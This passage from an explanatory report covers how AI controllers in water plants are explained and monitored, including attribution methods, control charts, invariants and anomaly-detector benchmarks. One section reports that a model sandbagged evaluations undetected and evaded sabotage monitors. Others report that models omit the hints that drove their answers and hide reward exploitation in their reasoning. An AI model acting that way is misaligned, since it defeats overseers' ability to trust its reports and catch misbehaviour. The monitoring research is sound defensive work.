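| Ordinary day (2.0 m, 100, 50) | 50% | −8 | +22.5 | +8.5 |
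| Ordinary night (2.0 m, 100, 20) | 56% | −8 | +25 | 0 |
| All zeros | 90% | −88 | +75 | −4 |

Each row adds up to 73%. The last row explains why the pump runs more slowly than it would with an empty tank, no demand and free electricity, a comparison no operator would make. In that row, the low power price of 20 euros appears as a reason to pump less because it is above zero.

The removal test has the same weakness. Replacing the price with 50 lowers the speed by 11 points, replacing it with 20 changes nothing, and replacing it with 0 raises the speed by 4. An explanation can therefore score well merely because it uses the same replacement values as the test.

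Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, measured how much this matters. They compared their own method with twelve others on six data sets, two of them recordings from industrial sensors. The models being explained classified recordings, so they were closer to a detector that watches equipment than to an AI controller. The researchers removed parts of each recording, replacing them with either a neutral filler or a plausible substitute from a statistical model. They then calculated the rank correlation between the importance the explanation gave each part and the effect of removing it. On the industrial data set FordA, with plausible substitutes, their method scored 0.864 and no other method reached 0.1. With the neutral filler, it scored 0.048, behind all twelve others, the best of which reached 0.410. The test used only 24 recordings, but a reversal this large means the ranking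 reflected how data was removed at least as much as the quality of the explanations.

### Two sensors in one tank

Correlated inputs cause a different problem. Suppose the tank has two level sensors, A and B, that always agree, and the AI uses only A. At 2.2 m the level's share is −8, and there are two defensible ways to divide it between the sensors. If the software changes each reading on its own and runs the model, A gets −8 and B gets nothing. If it instead calculates the expected output given each reading, each sensor gets −4, because either one reveals the level.

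The results are called marginal and conditional Shapley values. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) describes marginal values as true to the model and conditional values as true to the data, and notes that researchers disagree about which to use. The marginal values are more useful for overseeing the tank. If sensor A sticks at 2.0 m, the AI no longer slows the pump as the water rises, but if sensor B sticks, the AI's control of the pump doesn't change. The conditional values don't show this difference because they make the sensors look equally important.

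But to calculate marginal values, the software must run the model with A at 2.2 m and B at 2.0 m, which can't happen in one tank while both sensors work. Many plant readings are physically linked in this way. For example, inflow minus outflow determines how fast the level rises, so only two of those three readings can vary freely. According to *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), if d underlying causes drive n inputs, real data satisfy n − d constraints, and mixtures of actual and baseline values usually break them. This supports Sundararajan and colleagues' objection to running a model on such mixtures.

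*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that this can make attributions misleading when inputs are strongly correlated. Analysts in that study rated one variant the clearest even though it breaks the most constraints, so a clear explanation is not necessarily reliable. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) similarly objects that many attributions for anomaly detectors ignore the relationships between sensors.

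Impossible states still deserve some attention because a broken sensor can produce them. Suppose training had produced an AI that takes off 60 points per metre for sensor A and adds 20 for sensor B. While the sensors agree, it behaves the same as the original AI. Its marginal values are −12 and +4, and the +4 is a useful warning that if A sticks, this AI will pump harder as the water rises. The conditional values are still −4 and −4, so they don't reveal this danger.

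Menadjiev and colleagues avoid most impossible states by generating plausible replacements, but this adds a second model that can be wrong. That model's uncertainty estimates were poor on the data sets where the explanations scored best. The method also took 17.9 seconds to explain a single heartbeat. A network trained to imitate the explanations was about a thousand times faster, but its faithfulness score on heartbeat recordings was 0.56, compared with 0.87 for the original method. Such a network learns to explain one particular model, so a plant that updated its AI would also have to retrain the network. Otherwise, operators would still see explanations of the old controller.

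### When two methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) compared six explanation methods on four data sets and eight models and found that the methods often disagreed. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84% had encountered such disagreements in their daily work, and there seemed to be no principled way to resolve them.

*Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2026) applies two explanation methods, integrated gradients and SHAP, to a neural network that recognises faults in the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant used as a standard test problem. The network monitors the plant but doesn't control anything. For a fault in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water, both methods pointed to the reactor temperature, the temperature of the cooling water leaving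 the reactor, and the cooling water valve. For a random variation in the composition of a feed, integrated gradients again pointed to the reactor's cooling water and its valve, but SHAP pointed to the compressor's work and the cooling water leaving the separator. The network was 99% accurate on both faults.

Gravanis and colleagues consider SHAP the more informative method because the variables it ranked highest had moved further from normal. But a faithful explanation identifies the variables the network relied on, which may not be the ones that changed most in the plant. The network may have detected the fault from a smaller change in the cooling valve, in which case integrated gradients gave the faithful explanation. Replacing each pair of variables with normal values and running the network again would have been a more direct test.

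Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two attributions is correct, because methods with different assumptions measure different things. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions. Even agreement between methods is weak evidence. If both used a baseline of zeros, for example, SHAP and integrated gradients would agree that the night's cheap power reduced pumping.

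### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Suppose two controllers respond differently to the water level. The first lowers pump speed by 40 points per metre, as before. The second lowers it by 20 points between 2.0 and 2.1 m, then raises it by 12 points between 2.1 and 2.2 m and keeps raising it at that rate. At 2.2 m both have lowered the speed by 8 points, so SHAP and integrated gradients give the level a share of −8 in both cases. If the water then rises another 5 cm, the first controller slows the pump by 2 points and the second speeds it up by 6.

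Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such pairs exist for every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, each input gets the share it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

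The theorem assumes that inputs can vary continuously around their actual values and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question. For example, a baseline of 2.0 m is outside the neighbourhood if the question is about values within 5 cm of 2.2 m. The theorem also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near the actual value and vary freely elsewhere, which is true of moderately sized neural networks but not of linear rules.

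Suppose an engineer has to decide from the shares alone whether a controller speeds up as the tank fills. Sensitivity is the probability of catching a controller that does, and specificity is the probability of clearing one that doesn't, each for the hardest case of its kind. Then, whatever rule the engineer uses:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss does as well, with one half for each, so the sign check on the tank's shares is less reassuring than it looked. A level share of +8 would still be a good reason to investigate, but −8 doesn't establish that the pump slows as the water rises. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that even for one family of very simple curves, the sign of the share is wrong at least a quarter of the time.

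The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't show that attributions usually mislead. To test ordinary networks, the researchers trained ten on each of eight standard data sets (five of tables and three of images, none from a plant). They used attributions to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

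Bilodeau and colleagues leave several ways open. All of these methods are right about linear models, and a gradient is reliable for a small enough change. An owner can also run the model many times with different inputs. For one input, the probability of detecting a change after n random runs is

1 − (1 − 2ε / (L × δ))ⁿ

where ε is the smallest change that matters, δ the range to search, and L the steepest slope that the model can have. The narrowest possible bump of height ε is 2ε/L wide, so each run has at least that chance of landing on it. If the tank's engineer wants to find any change of 2 points within half a metre, and the speed can't change by more than 400 points per metre, the bump is at least 1 cm wide. A hundred runs then find it with a probability of about 87%, and two hundred with about 98%. The method raises no false alarms, but the number of runs grows exponentially with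 the number of inputs that vary together.

Sweeping the level from 2.0 to 3.0 m and looking at the curve is therefore a better way to answer a question such as "does the pump slow down as the tank fills?" than reading the level's share. The sweep takes a computer moments and would have exposed the second controller at once.

### When the AI writes its own explanation

An AI adviser built on a language model can state its reasons in words, and many recent models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. This chain of thought is another output of the model, not a record of its computation, so it may not mention what drove the answer.

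To test whether a model's explanation is true to what it did, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint at a particular answer, such as a remark that an expert favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and a complete explanation would mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

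Young extended the test to 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint over 41,832 runs. The models acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of cases. The rate was lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and hints that invited the model to agree with someone's opinion (53.9%). A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

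A keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) analyses the same data and reports that the reasoning and answer diverged in 55.4% of the cases where the hint worked. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. A plant that stores only its AI adviser's final answers would therefore lose most of the acknowledgements.

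These were exam questions, so the percentages don't carry over to plant advice, but the same situation could easily arise there. If a shift log contains the remark "I think pump 2 is failing", the adviser might recommend replacing pump 2 and cite only vibration readings. The operator would then mistake the recommendation for independent confirmation of a colleague's hunch.

Not everyone accepts that reasoning is unfaithful if it doesn't mention a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a text can mention a hint that had no influence. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that a hint may act as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences, and tests this by restarting the model from different points in the text and measuring how the distribution of answers shifts. The dispute matters less to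 the operator, because an explanation that omits the colleague's remark leaves out something the operator needs to know, whatever the reason.

Language models can also act as agents, using software tools to carry out a series of steps. Developers use a second program to check the agent's reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour, and they call the ease of doing so monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The model's safety documentation, as quoted in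 The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

OpenAI adds that most of these findings come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors. It also says that it saw no evidence of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than Sol. The company benefits commercially from the last claim but not from admitting the decrease, so the admission is easier to believe. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were more worried that Astra's reported design, the looped Transformer, would set a precedent and eventually lead to models with completely opaque reasoning.

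Young cites work by Baker and colleagues arguing that reading the reasoning is still worthwhile, because even an incomplete account can be enough for a monitor if misbehaviour shows up in it often enough. Young also cites an experiment on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. OpenAI has said that such monitoring helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour, according to Gizmodo, and it now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools. But Young reports that when Chen and colleagues' models learned to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

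If an agent in a plant writes something suspicious in its reasoning, that is a good reason to stop it, but the absence of such signs is weak evidence that its actions are safe. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought.

One such way is to study a model's internal representations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers have begun to try this on models that forecast measurements over time. *NVExplain* (2026) traces how a forecaster's internal state changes to identify which past values influenced the forecast. In preliminary results, the explanations were both faithful and stable in some cases, including weather data, but *NVExplain* advises caution where the internal states are unstable. Weather records resemble plant data in form, but a forecaster doesn't control equipment such as valves, so the results provide little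 evidence about explanations of an AI controller.

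## How does continuous monitoring detect unsafe behaviour?

Every detector compares what happens with an expected value. Detectors differ mainly in where that value comes from: an engineer's limit, the statistics of past readings, the physics of the plant, or a trained model. The comparison doesn't require knowing why an AI ordered a pump speed, and it works the same way whether a neural network, a PID loop or a person is in control. Engineers developed nearly all of these methods to monitor the plant, but most can also monitor an AI if given different data.

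### Limits and rates

The simplest detector compares one measurement with a fixed limit, such as the tank's 2.5 m alarm. A rate limit caps how much the measurement can change between successive readings. Suppose the tank has a floor area of 200 m² and the software reads the level every six minutes. The pump delivers at most 200 m³ per hour, so even if the town used no water, the level could rise by only 10 cm between readings. A jump of 30 cm therefore means the sensor is faulty or someone has tampered with its signal.

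Such limits require knowledge of the plant but no training data, and they stay valid when a supplier updates the AI. However, they miss faults whose effects stay within them. Suppose a valve on an old filling line no longer closes fully, and 20 m³ per hour enters the tank without passing a meter. The AI slows the pump by 40 points of speed, or 80 m³ per hour, for each metre the water rises. On an ordinary day the flows balance again when the pump is delivering 20 m³ per hour less, and the level settles at 2.25 m, which takes up half the tank's margin without setting off the alarm.

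*Statistical Process Control of Multivariate Processes* (MacGregor and Kourti, 1995) describes this as a general effect of feedback control. The controller compensates for a disturbance by moving the variation from the measurement it holds steady to the equipment it adjusts. The paper recommends monitoring the process and its controller together, so that someone finds and removes the cause. An AI controller that holds the level better can therefore hide a fault like this one for longer.

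### Adding up small deviations

To find the leaking valve, the software has to predict the level. The next level follows from the last one and the metered flows:

predicted level = last level + (metered inflow − metered outflow) × time between readings / floor area

The residual is the observed level minus the predicted one. In six minutes the valve lets in 2 m³, which raises the level by 1 cm over an area of 200 m², so the residuals average 1 cm instead of zero. They still average 1 cm after the level has settled at 2.25 m and the trend on the operator's screen is flat.

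Suppose inaccuracies in the flow meters normally scatter the residuals around zero with a standard deviation (σ, a measure of typical scatter) of 1 cm. The Shewhart chart, the classic control chart, raises an alarm when a single value is more than 3σ from its normal average, here 3 cm. If the scatter follows a bell curve, this happens by chance about once in 370 readings. The leaking valve shifts the average residual to 1 cm, so a residual has to be more than 2 cm above this new average to raise an alarm. That takes about 44 readings on average, or almost four and a half hours at ten readings an hour.

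The Shewhart chart is slow because it judges each reading on its own. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence in two running totals, one for upward and one for downward shifts:

C⁺ = max(0, previous C⁺ + z − k)

C⁻ = max(0, previous C⁻ − z − k)

Here z is the latest residual divided by σ, and the chart raises an alarm when either total exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting k each time pulls the totals back towards zero while the residuals are only noise. The reset at zero stops a total from going negative during a long quiet period, which would delay the alarm for a real shift. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift that engineers most want to catch, so k is 0.5 for a shift of 1σ. The table shows the upward total, with an h of 5, for a valve that starts to leak just before reading 5.

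| Reading | Residual (cm) | Running total C⁺ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| 10 | −0.4 | 3.3 |
| 11 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| 12 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| 13 | 0.3 | 4.6 |
| 14 | 1.5 | 5.6, alarm |

No residual comes near 3 cm, so the Shewhart chart raises no alarm. The CUSUM raises one at the tenth reading after the leak began, which is one hour in. It can also be used to estimate when the leak started, because the shift probably began just after the total was last zero. In this case that is reading 5, so an engineer would know which hour of the maintenance log to check.

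These residuals are invented, but a delay of ten readings is typical. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average number of readings before an alarm for several charts. One of these is the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart. With the weight of 0.2 used here, each new average is 0.2 times the latest value plus 0.8 times the previous average.

| Size of the shift | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) | EWMA (weight 0.2) |
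|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The CUSUM detects shifts of up to 2σ faster than the three-sigma chart and raises fewer false alarms. The three-sigma chart is faster only for large jumps, so engineers often run both.

Keeping a running total also helps against an attacker. *Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production* cites an argument by Urbina and colleagues that detectors should be compared by the damage an undetected attacker can still do at a given rate of false alarms. On industrial test beds, they found detectors with a memory, such as CUSUM, preferable to those without. Suppose an attacker falsifies the tank's level signal so that each reading is slightly lower than predicted. Ignoring ordinary scatter, a three-sigma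 chart allows almost 3 cm per reading, so after ten readings the tank could hold nearly 30 cm more water than the screen shows. The CUSUM allows 5 cm in total plus 0.5 cm per reading, or 10 cm after ten readings.

### How far apart should false alarms be?

Engineers choose h by deciding how often they can tolerate a false alarm. Bourazas gives an approximation for the average number of readings between false alarms on one side of the chart:

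average run ≈ (eᵇ − b − 1) / (2k²), where b = 2k × (h + 1.166)

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, b is 6.166 and the average run before a false alarm is about 938 readings. The tank's chart covers shifts in both directions, which halves the run to 469, close to the exact value of 465. Raising h to 6 lengthens the run to almost 1,290 readings, while the average delay in detecting a 1σ shift grows only from about 10 readings to 12. False alarms therefore become much less frequent, but detection takes twelve minutes longer. Whether the plant can accept that delay depends on how fast the fault can do harm, which can't be determined statistically.

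At ten readings an hour, a run of 465 readings between false alarms lasts less than two days. A plant with a hundred such charts would get a false alarm about every 28 minutes.

The formula also assumes that successive values are independent. Bourazas shows that if each reading carries over half of the previous reading's deviation, a chart designed for one false alarm in 200 readings produces one in 38. The raw water level carries over almost all of its deviation, because the tank can't empty in six minutes, so a chart of the level itself would alarm constantly. The standard remedy is to chart the residual, since the prediction already accounts for the last level. This remedy is only as good as the prediction. If a flow meter reads slightly high for hours at a time, successive residuals are still related, and false alarms are more frequent than the rate given in the table.

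### Several measurements at once

Some faults show only in how measurements relate to each other. Suppose a pump's speed averages 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, its metered flow averages 100 m³ per hour with a standard deviation of 20, and the two have a correlation of 0.95. If the speed is 65% and the flow is 70 m³ per hour, each is only 1.5σ from its average, so neither measurement's control chart raises an alarm. But at 65% the pump should deliver 130 m³ per hour, so either something is blocking it or the meter is wrong. MacGregor and Kourti illustrate the problem with a product whose two quality measurements both stayed within their charts' limits, so the only sign of trouble with one lot was a customer's complaint.

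Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which measurements normally vary together and keeps the few that account for most of the variation. This works in large plants because, as MacGregor and Kourti point out, a handful of underlying events drives hundreds of measurements. For the pump, one direction is enough: speed and flow rising together. If x₁ and x₂ are the two measurements, each expressed as a number of standard deviations from its average, the position along that direction is t = (x₁ + x₂)/√2. The software then calculates two statistics:

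T² = Σ over the kept directions of tᵢ² / sᵢ²

Q = Σ over the measurements of (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

sᵢ² is the normal variance along direction i, here 1.95, and x̂ⱼ is the value of measurement j that the kept directions reproduce. T² shows how far the plant has moved in a familiar direction. Q, also known as the squared prediction error, shows how far it has left the familiar pattern. In this example Q works out as (x₁ − x₂)²/2.

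| Pump speed and flow | T² (99% limit 6.6) | Q (99% limit 0.33) | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 118 m³/h | 0.9 | 0.005 | Normal |
| 90%, 180 m³/h | 16.4 | 0 | Unusual demand, but pump and meter agree |
| 65%, 70 m³/h | 0 | 4.5 | Blockage or faulty meter |

PCA needs data from a period of normal operation, but normal can be hard to define. Yamanaka, Namba and colleagues (2024), in *A New Approach to Multivariate Statistical Process Control*, applied the method to a municipal wastewater plant in Japan. The plant's control system collects about a thousand variables every minute, of which they selected 82 as candidates for the models. They argue that such a plant has no single normal state, because temperature, sewage and storm water keep changing it and because sensors often fail or need replacing. In a two-month trial with the plant's operators, the software therefore refitted its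 models every two weeks to the latest two weeks of data. Refitting keeps false alarms down, but if nobody had found the leaking valve by the next update, the new model would have treated the leak as normal.

Yamanaka and colleagues also merged the two statistics, because they thought the distinction would make the display harder for operators to understand:

C = ½ × (Q / limit of Q + T² / limit of T²)

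The display rescales C to run from 0 to 1 and lists the eight measurements that contribute most. This makes it easier to read, but because C is an average, it can hide a fault. If Q is 80% above its limit and T² is close to zero, C is about 0.9, which is below its limit of 1, so no alarm sounds. Operators also can no longer tell a busy day from a broken meter using the single number alone, although the list of contributing measurements may help.

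### Rules that water has to obey

The tank's level prediction relied on a physical balance that holds regardless of the pump's history. Engineers call such a rule a process invariant. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) describes two kinds at SWaT, a small but working water treatment plant used for security experiments. The balance between a tank's level and its flows must hold in every state of the plant, within a threshold set by experiment. Other rules apply only in certain states. For example, when an inlet valve is open, the flow meter on that line must show a flow.

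*Gamifying Education and Research on ICS Security* (2017) describes writing these checks into the PLCs' own programs, so each PLC tests its invariants in the same cycle in which it reads the sensors and computes its control actions. The checks therefore keep running if the network to the control room fails, but an attacker who can rewrite a PLC's program can delete them.

An alarm from an invariant needs little explanation. If the tank level rose 3 cm but the metered flows explain only 2 cm of that rise, a person can check the discrepancy with a calculator. Invariants based on physics also remain valid when an AI takes over control, whereas patterns learned from past operation may not. Suppose operators always filled the tank by day, and a detector learned from their records that the pump runs slowly at night. If the AI starts filling the tank at night because power is cheaper, that detector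 will raise an alarm every night, even though the flows and level still balance.

Writing invariants by hand takes time, so researchers have tried to automate the work. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) lists methods that extract them from past plant records. In *INVARLLM* (2024), a language model proposes rules, and a statistical test scores each one against plant data. For SWaT, the researchers kept the rules that scored above 0.386. One rejected rule scored 0.348 because it left out some of the pipes connected to the tank. Including those flows raised the score to 0.712. This approach seems sensible because a plausible but false rule from the language model should fail the test. However, a true rule can also fail if the plant data don't cover the conditions in which it applies.

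An invariant can only cover flows that are measured. Without a meter on the tank's outflow, for example, there would be no balance to check. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* cites an audit in which extracted invariants flagged only 13 to 16 of 36 physical attacks on SWaT, partly because some attacks hit stages without meters.

### A network that predicts the plant

A neural network can learn relationships that no engineer has written down. It receives recent readings from every sensor and actuator and calculates what each value should be, and the software compares these values with the actual readings. Engineers train the network only on data from normal operation, so it needs no examples of faults or attacks, but the training data must not contain any.

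Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, built a detector of this type for SWaT's 51 sensors and actuators, using averages over ten seconds. The network learns how each device's readings change over time and which other devices help to predict them. For a measurement such as a tank level, the error is the squared difference between the real and the calculated value, and on-off states get a comparable penalty. The anomaly score is the average error over all devices:

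s = (1/N) × (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N)

The score averages the errors of 51 devices, so a large error at one device raises it by only a fifty-first of that error. A disturbance that spreads through the plant therefore raises the score much more than a fault that stays at one sensor. Engineers can instead chart each device's error separately, but then they have to set 51 thresholds, each of which can trigger false alarms.

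The tank's balance gives a residual in centimetres, which has a known physical meaning. The network's score has no unit and follows no particular distribution, so the three-sigma rule doesn't help to set its threshold.

### Thresholds by rank, and how drift breaks them

Conformal prediction sets a threshold without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. Engineers run the trained detector on data from normal operation that they kept out of its training, then choose a threshold that only a small share α of the scores exceeded. Suppose they have 999 scores and want false alarms on at most 1% of readings. They use the 990th smallest score as the threshold. If the plant still behaves as it did when they collected the data, the next score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. Only 10 of those places lie above the threshold, so the probability of a false alarm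 is 1%. The same reasoning applies whether the scores come from a neural network, a PCA model or the tank's residual.

Koistinen and colleagues applied the method to increases in the score rather than to the score itself:

c = max(0, current score − previous score)

This prevents one long disturbance from setting off the same alarm every ten seconds. But if a pump wears out gradually, each increase in the score is too small to cross the threshold. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test on the original score would detect the gradual rise.

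They chose an α of 0.001, which at one reading every ten seconds means a false alarm about every three hours. Their six days of normal data were too few for a stricter guarantee. They also cite an industry view that even one false alarm in six months can be too many, which would require an α of about one in a million. Setting that threshold by ranking normal readings would take at least a million of them, or 116 days without a fault or a change in the plant.

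The guarantee assumes that the old and new scores are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. Consecutive readings rarely meet this assumption perfectly, and drift violates it outright. When Koistinen and colleagues ran a detector from 2015 on normal data from 2017, false alarms rose from 1 in 1,000 readings to about 1 in 100, or three to four an hour. Many came from the same few sensors, including one that measures water quality.

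The alarm threshold is set to give a known rate of false alarms, so a sustained increase above that rate is a sign that the plant or its sensors have changed. Operators still have to rule out a real problem.

Engineers can respond to drift by recalculating the threshold from recent normal scores, which is much quicker than retraining the network. Koistinen and colleagues recalibrated the 2015 detector on data from 2017 and applied it to data from 2019. The false-alarm rate returned to its promised level, but the detector no longer caught attacks effectively. They suspect that the relationships between the devices had changed as well as the range of the readings. In the tank, higher demand during a hot summer changes the range, and a new threshold helps with that. A new pump that delivers 3 m³ per hour per point of speed instead of 2 changes the relationship between pump speed and flow, which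 requires a new model.

A conformal threshold limits the rate of false alarms but does not guarantee that the detector will catch faults. Even a detector that never raises an alarm meets that limit, so a supplier who quotes only the guaranteed false-alarm rate has not told the buyer how well the detector catches faults.

### Watching the AI itself

All these methods can also be applied to an AI's inputs, outputs and errors. In the maintenance example from CISA and ASD's ACSC, engineers plot the model's predicted downtime on a control chart. Suppose the predictions for one pump average 6 hours a month with a standard deviation of 1 hour. A prediction of 9.5 hours would be above the three-sigma limit of 9 hours, so an engineer would investigate. The chart doesn't show whether the pump or the model has changed, so the engineer has to compare the prediction with the pump's vibration readings.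 A model that has frozen and predicts exactly 6 hours every month would stay within the limits, so the monitor also needs a lower limit on how much the predictions vary.

Monitoring can check whether each of the AI's inputs lies within the range it had in the training data, and then whether the combination of inputs is familiar. PCA can do the second check. MacGregor and Kourti describe a high Q as a sign that the PCA model isn't valid for that observation. If engineers fitted the PCA to the AI's training data, a high Q is also a warning about the AI. This check would catch the price feed that freezes at the night rate, provided that the price normally rises and falls with demand. Each input is within its range, but at noon the combination of high demand and a low price gives a high Q. The same alarm would sound on a windy day when power really was cheap, so an unfamiliar input is a reason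 to trust the AI less but isn't evidence that it has made a mistake.

Single readings don't reveal a gradual change, so a third check compares whole periods. If 10% of the demand forecasts in the training data were above 140 and 30% of last month's were, the town has changed even though every forecast was in range. A common measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is the largest difference between the two percentages at any threshold. The usual significance tables for it assume independent readings. Plant readings are related to one another, so the tables exaggerate the significance of a difference, a problem similar to the one related readings cause in control charts.

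A monitor can check the AI's outputs against limits on their value and rate of change, as it does the water level. A rule might forbid the pump speed to change by more than 10 points a minute, or to exceed 40% when the water is above 2.5 m. The second rule would have caught the fault revealed by the counterfactual explanation described earlier, because the tank's AI still orders 61% at 2.5 m when demand is high and power is cheap. Checking these rules requires no access to the model, so an owner can apply them to a product even if its supplier keeps everything else about it secret.

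A simple conventional controller can run in parallel as a reference, receiving the same readings but with no connection to the pump, while the software charts the difference between its orders and the AI's. For example, a rule might order 50% speed at 2.0 m and reduce it by 100 percentage points per metre of rise. At 2.2 m it would order 30%, compared with the AI's 73%. That gap alone doesn't show a fault, because the AI is meant to use the forecast and the price, which the rule ignores. The gap is more informative when it is larger than usual for similar conditions. At 2.5 m the rule would stop the pump, so the AI's order of 61% warrants an immediate check. The method requires a working reference controller, which the engineers at Yokkaichi lacked.

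Once outcomes are known, an AI's prediction errors can be treated as residuals and plotted on a control chart. Suppose the demand forecast is normally off by about 10 m³ per hour. On the night when the forecast is 140 and the town uses 90, the pump, the tank and the AI's arithmetic are all in order, but the error is 50, five times the usual size, and the alarm sounds at the first reading, after six minutes. The water takes about 84 minutes to climb from 2.2 m to the high alarm, so the forecast error gives a much earlier warning than the level.

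For other models, operators find out late, or never, whether a prediction was correct. When a maintenance model predicts that a bearing will fail within a month and the crew replaces it, nobody learns whether it would have failed. Inspecting the old bearing gives part of the answer. Leaving some doubtful bearings in place would give more, but few plants could accept that risk. CISA and ASD's ACSC ask owners to set performance indicators for the AI and review them regularly with suppliers and operators. A maintenance model's indicators will be based on few confirmed cases, so a sharp fall in accuracy could take months to detect.

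To monitor an AI agent, software needs a record of its actions. An agent may read a log, query a database, draft a work order and change a setpoint, and a chart of any single number would miss most of that. CISA and ASD's ACSC ask for the AI to have a separate identity so that its actions can be told apart from an operator's. If an agent uses an operator's account to raise the tank's setpoint from 2.0 m to 2.4 m, the log shows an operator making an unusual but permitted change. If the agent has its own account, the same change can trigger a rule that forbids agents to change setpoints. Software can also count how often the agent acts and flag a command that it has never used before. The agencies also recommend recording network connections to the AI and tracking which data leaves the plant, by device and by identity.

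This kind of monitoring needs a list of what the agent may do and a log that the agent can't edit. It can check every action without relying on the agent's stated reasons, but it can miss a harmful sequence of individually permitted actions.

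## How well do anomaly detectors perform when tested?

To test a detector, researchers need one recording of normal operation to train it on and another in which they know exactly when something went wrong. Owners would not let them damage a working waterworks, so they attack small test plants and simulations instead. The results measure how well detectors monitor a plant, so they are only indirect evidence of how well detectors monitor an AI controller.

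### Where the test data come from

The most widely used recording comes from SWaT, the small water treatment plant in Singapore. Wolsing (2026) reports in *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* that the plant ran normally for seven days in December 2015, and that researchers launched 36 attacks over the next four days. They manipulated the process from a position between the PLCs and the supervisory system. One attack forced a tank's inlet valve open, and the level rose past its usual maximum of about 800 mm. Another switched on a backup pump while the main pump was already running. Koistinen and colleagues count 41 attacks in the same recording but note that five had no physical effect, which would explain the difference.

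Wolsing also describes three other common data sets.

| Data set | What it records | Normal data for training | Attacks | Values recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Small working water treatment plant | 7 days | 36 in 4 days | 51, every second |
| WADI | Small working water distribution network | 14 days | 14 in 2 days | 127, every second |
| HAI | Boiler, turbine and water storage rigs, joined by a simulated power grid | 2.5 days in the file that Wolsing uses | 50 in under 5 days | 79, every second |
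| BATADAL | Simulated water network of a town | About a year | 14 in under 9 months | 43, every hour |

Researchers can rerun the Tennessee Eastman Process, the simulated chemical plant on which Gravanis and colleagues compared explanations, to create the faults they need. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) modified the simulator to generate more than 200 attacks, which they used to test whether explanations of alarms identify the manipulated component. Simulated faults are less realistic, though, because a simulated sensor fails only in the ways that someone has programmed.

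The recordings from physical plants have their own flaws. The SWaT researchers carried out each attack only once, so nobody can tell whether a detector that caught an attack would catch it again under slightly different conditions. Wolsing considers WADI and BATADAL nearly useless for judging whether a detector can find a particular type of attack, because they contain so few attacks. In a dataset with 14 attacks, catching one more changes the detection rate by 7 percentage points.

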